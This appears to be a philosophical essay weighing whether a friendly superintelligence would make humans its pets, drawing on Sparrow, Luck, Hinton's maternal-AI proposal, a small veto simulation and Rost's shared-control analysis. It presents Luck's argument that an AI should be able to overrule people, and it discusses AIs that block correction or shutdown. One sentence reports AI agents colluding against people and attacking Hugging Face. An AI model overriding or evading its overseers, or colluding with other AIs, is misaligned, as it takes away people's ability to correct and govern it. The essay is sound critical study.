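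The test works only if people know whom they depend on. In Max Tegmark's Protector God scenario, the AI is hidden, so people could look everyone they met in the eye and never pander to anybody while the AI still had power over all their choices. The AI dominates them by Pettit's definition, but they feel none of the anxiety Sparrow describes. Anyone who thinks a loss must affect somebody's experience will see little wrong with this scenario, and Sparrow's argument gives them no reason to change their mind.

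Sparrow concludes that making AI friendly is a distraction, and that people have a strong reason to stop research that might lead to superintelligence. He says he struggles to form an opinion on whether AI research will lead to it. He also accepts that people should agree to become an AI's pets in some circumstances, as long as they recognise the prospect as a threat.

One problem for arguments of this kind is that the capacity to interfere is so common. An army could overthrow most elected governments, and three neighbours could overpower almost anyone on their street. If that capacity alone were enough for domination, nobody would ever have been free. A republican can answer that courts, rival institutions and the fear of punishment deter such acts, and that freedom comes in degrees. This answer helps Sparrow's argument, because these things would not deter a superintelligence that could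 defeat every attempt to restrain it.

But if freedom comes in degrees, a powerful AI might also increase it. It could protect a wife from a husband who beats her, or a population from its secret police. Pettit once suggested that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain the kind of republic he recommends. People with cruel masters might reasonably prefer a single kind master, even one they could never get rid of.

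### Luck's comparison with God

The philosopher Morgan Luck responded to Sparrow by applying the same argument to God. Luck sets it out as follows:

1. People should want freedom.
2. If they should want freedom, they should want nothing to dominate them.
3. If they should want nothing to dominate them, they should want there to be no friendly superintelligence.
4. They should therefore want there to be no friendly superintelligence.

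Sparrow's reasoning changes little if we replace "a friendly superintelligence" with "God". A perfectly good God could interfere in any human choice, nobody could overthrow God, and few people would expect to meet God as an equal. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should apparently also hope that there is no God, however good. Some people do hope that. For example, the writer Christopher Hitchens, who compared God to a dictator and was glad to think there wasn't one, could have accepted this conclusion as well as Sparrow's conclusion about AI.

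Luck is writing for people who would like a good God to exist. He finds that all of Sparrow's reasons for the third premise also apply to God, so he proposes giving up the first premise instead. To show why, he imagines a future in which people have used AI to transform themselves and become decadent. They decide to protect their luxuries by attacking any alien civilisation that might one day threaten them. If their AI can't act against their wishes, they destroy or dominate all other sentient life. Luck thinks a future in which the AI can stop them, and does, is clearly better, even though that AI dominates people.

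He concludes that people should want to be optimally free rather than completely free, meaning that they have as much freedom as possible while something wise and good can still step in when that is right. It would not interfere with a parent who scolded a child slightly too harshly, but it would stop one who burned a child with a cigarette.

Luck's example is about protecting victims, and most republicans already agree that the law may stop people from killing others. The example therefore doesn't show that an AI should be able to overrule people about their own lives, as an owner does with a pet. People could also agree in advance to rules against attacking aliens, much as constitutions limit what a majority can do. Luck could answer that a majority corrupt enough to plan such an attack would repeal the rules first.

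The parallel with God is weakest on goodness. Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God, in which perfect goodness follows from knowing everything and being perfectly free. An AI's goodness would depend on its training, and intelligence wouldn't guarantee it. People can also choose whether to build a superintelligence, and trying to build a good one could produce a bad one, a risk that hoping for a good God doesn't carry.

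In a short published reply, *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”* (2024), Koutsakis and Giannakaki call Luck's approach highly problematic if people understand how the superintelligence works, and even more problematic if they don't. Ignorance would make things worse because people who couldn't follow the AI's reasoning would have to judge it by its results, and Rost points out that the AI could anticipate and influence the measures they used.

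Luck claims only that if a friendly superintelligence were the right kind of master, the loss of human freedom would not by itself make the superintelligence's existence bad. He isn't confident that it would be that kind of master. Even if it were, the lost freedom could still be a real loss, just as someone whose life depends on an amputation still loses a leg. Sparrow allows that people might sometimes have to accept becoming pets, so the two philosophers disagree mostly about how much the loss matters.

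### What else a pet lacks

Neither philosopher says much about affection, which distinguishes keeping a pet from keeping a prisoner. In his 1984 book *Dominance and Affection*, the geographer Yi-Fu Tuan argued that affection is not the opposite of dominance, and that dominance produces a pet rather than a victim when it is combined with affection. People adore pugs, for example, and have bred them with faces so flat that many struggle to breathe.

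Even an owner who wants only the best for a dog decides whether it breeds, where it goes and often when it dies. Owners have their dogs neutered, and having a sick dog put down may be an act of kindness. Doing either to a competent adult without consent would be a terrible wrong, even if the decision was a good one. For example, sterilising a woman without her consent wrongs her even if she never wanted children.

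People can think about whether to have a family or how they want to die, and as far as anyone knows dogs can't, so a human pet would lose much more than a dog does. If a keeper bred people who no longer cared about such decisions, like the corgi-like creatures in *AI 2027*, nobody would complain because nobody capable of complaining would be left.

Most pets also have no work that anyone depends on. Stuart Russell worries that people who leave everything to machines will forget how to run their own civilisation, which he calls enfeeblement, and he compares them to passengers on a cruise ship. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, thinks people could lose something more basic, the ability to care about anything. Rousse treats caring as a set of skills that need practice, including noticing that something matters, putting a vague concern into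 words, committing to a person or project without a guarantee, and making and keeping promises. An AI that always supplied the words and recommended the best option would take away that practice.

Rousse offers a philosophical argument but no evidence that people who use AI care less about things. People still play chess passionately although software has beaten the best players for decades, which is some reason to doubt the claim. But chess differs from jobs like nursing and farming, where people know that others need them. If an AI did all the necessary work, people would still have families and friends who needed them, unless those families and friends came to prefer the AI's company.

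### Pet, child, ward and citizen

Being in someone else's power is not always wrong. Parents have enormous power over small children, and the philosopher Anca Gheaus, whom Luck cites, argues that removing all of it would deprive children of intimacy and adequate care. She wants parents to dominate their children as little as possible. Courts also appoint guardians for some adults, called wards, who can't look after themselves.

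| | Who decides | Who can check them | Main purpose | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet | The owner | Other people, through animal-welfare laws | Mostly the owner's enjoyment | The owner gives the animal away or has it put down |
| Child | The parents, less and less as the child grows | Relatives, teachers and courts | Raising an independent adult | The child grows up |
| Ward | The guardian, sometimes only on certain matters | The court | Protecting someone who can't manage alone | The ward recovers, or a court ends it |
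| Citizen | The government, within the law | Voters, courts and the press | Living together on fair terms | Voters replace the government, or the citizen emigrates |

The singer Britney Spears spent 13 years under a conservatorship, California's version of guardianship. She was wealthy throughout and released albums and performed for much of that time, but other people controlled her money and many of her personal decisions. A judge ended the arrangement in 2021, after she told the court that she wanted it to stop. The court could do this because it had more power than her guardians.

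A superintelligence's wards would have no such court to turn to, and its children would never grow up, because the gap in ability would remain or widen. The arrival of something more intelligent also probably wouldn't turn adults into children or wards. Courts appoint guardians when people can't manage their own lives, and having a neighbour who could manage your life better isn't grounds for appointing one. Similarly, a dietitian may know what you should eat but has no right to control your meals. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund's name for the mistake of treating expertise as authority, the "expert/boss fallacy".

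### Hinton's artificial mothers

In 2025, Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving AI a mother's instincts, which would put people in the position of the child. He wants developers to make AI care about people instead of trying to dominate it (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*). "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies," he said (Fortune, 2025). He was still making the case at a science festival in Tenerife in October 2026 (Magdaleno, 2026, *KI als Mutter*).

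Hinton describes the baby as controlling its mother. In Pettit's terms, the baby has influence without control. Its crying affects her because she cares, and she decides what the crying means and what to do about it. A column on TechCentral.ie quotes Hinton as contrasting an assistant, whom you can fire, with a mother, whom you can't. He meant this as a point in favour of mothers, but it is also what Sparrow objects to. The column criticises the idea as sexist for treating care as feminine. Hinton could avoid that complaint by talking about parents instead, but people couldn't dismiss a parent either.

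Good parents, unlike pet owners, try to make themselves unnecessary. Rousse draws on the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who describes good care as support for the other person's growing independence. An artificial mother that met this standard would teach people instead of doing everything for them, and would hand decisions back whenever it could. That would be much better than life as a pet. But to make itself unnecessary, it would have to make people as capable as itself or give up its power over them, and Hinton's proposal doesn't require either.

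The affection also might not last. In 2025 Hinton predicted that most artificial mothers wouldn't want to lose their maternal instincts, because they wouldn't want people to die. He seemed less sure in Tenerife, where, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), he questioned whether a protective disposition could survive in a system able to change its own code.

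*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) tested a very small version of the idea. In a simulated world, a few people sometimes get thirsty and ask for water. A "child" network earns rewards for its own task, while a "mother" network teaches it to judge how its actions will affect the people. The child scores each possible action from 0 to 1. It rules out any action below 0.5 if a better one is available, and chooses among the rest according to its own reward.

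No reward can outweigh the veto, whereas a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty. If the child only lost 100 points for letting someone go thirsty, it would still do so for a task worth 150. In tests, the networks with this protection caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

The result holds only as long as nothing interferes with the veto or the rules for further learning. Balogh has no general proof that the child would choose to keep them, which is what Hinton was unsure about. The veto is also more like the built-in limits Sparrow considered than like a mother's love. The people in the simulation have no say in what counts as harm, because the designer fixed the list before training. Even a perfect real-world version might keep people safe without letting them govern themselves.

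### Would a right to leave, shared control or binding limits help?

A cat that can move in with the neighbours has some power over its owner, and a right to leave might give people similar power over an AI. But they would need somewhere to go that the AI didn't control, with enough land and energy to live on. If the AI could cancel the right whenever it liked, they would have only its permission to leave, much as people in the Culture novels depend on the Minds' customs. That permission would still be worth having, because a kind AI would learn from people leaving that something was wrong.

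Shared control would change more. Rost imagines a superintelligence with authority over a single area, such as checking whether countries are keeping to a treaty. Human institutions decide everything else, renew the AI's mandate at regular intervals, and can suspend or dissolve it. Even assuming the AI at least tries to do its job, Rost finds structural problems on four of six tests of good government.

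Two of the problems look solvable with better institutions. One is that relying on a single AI creates a single point of failure. The other is that the AI's mandate would tend to grow, possibly without the AI breaking any rules. Legislators who saw how well it did its first job might give it a second, then a third during a pandemic or a financial crash. People could end up as pets even if each step had democratic approval.

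The other two problems are that citizens couldn't understand the AI's reasons and that it would dominate them. Rost thinks these problems require new political theory, because existing theories assume that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. A legal power to dissolve the AI would help little if people couldn't use it against the AI's will.

Several superintelligences might keep one another in check, a possibility that Rost mentions but doesn't analyse. People could then appeal to one AI against another. But the AIs might also cooperate against people's wishes, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face.

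Binding limits would make the biggest difference, if they worked. Sparrow wondered whether a machine that couldn't want certain things would be a genuine agent. Luck replies, persuasively, that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody considers them lesser agents for it. The practical doubts are harder to answer. Nobody yet knows how to impose such limits on a superintelligence, and if nobody could change them, a mistake in them might be permanent.

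If people could change the limits, and could correct the AI or switch it off in ways it couldn't block, it would not dominate them in Pettit's sense, however intelligent it was. They would be like citizens with an extremely able civil service. But such an AI would still be under human control, and the fear of becoming a pet is about what happens after people lose that control.

Luck compares the decision to build a superintelligence to boarding a plane. If the best possible outcome were a hijacking in which everyone eventually got off safely, nobody would board, whatever the odds of a crash. Likewise, if life as a pet is bad and also the best that people can hope for, they should refuse to build the superintelligence. But someone who believes that a rival company or country will build it anyway can't avoid the risk by refusing, and has good reason to hope that it will be kind.
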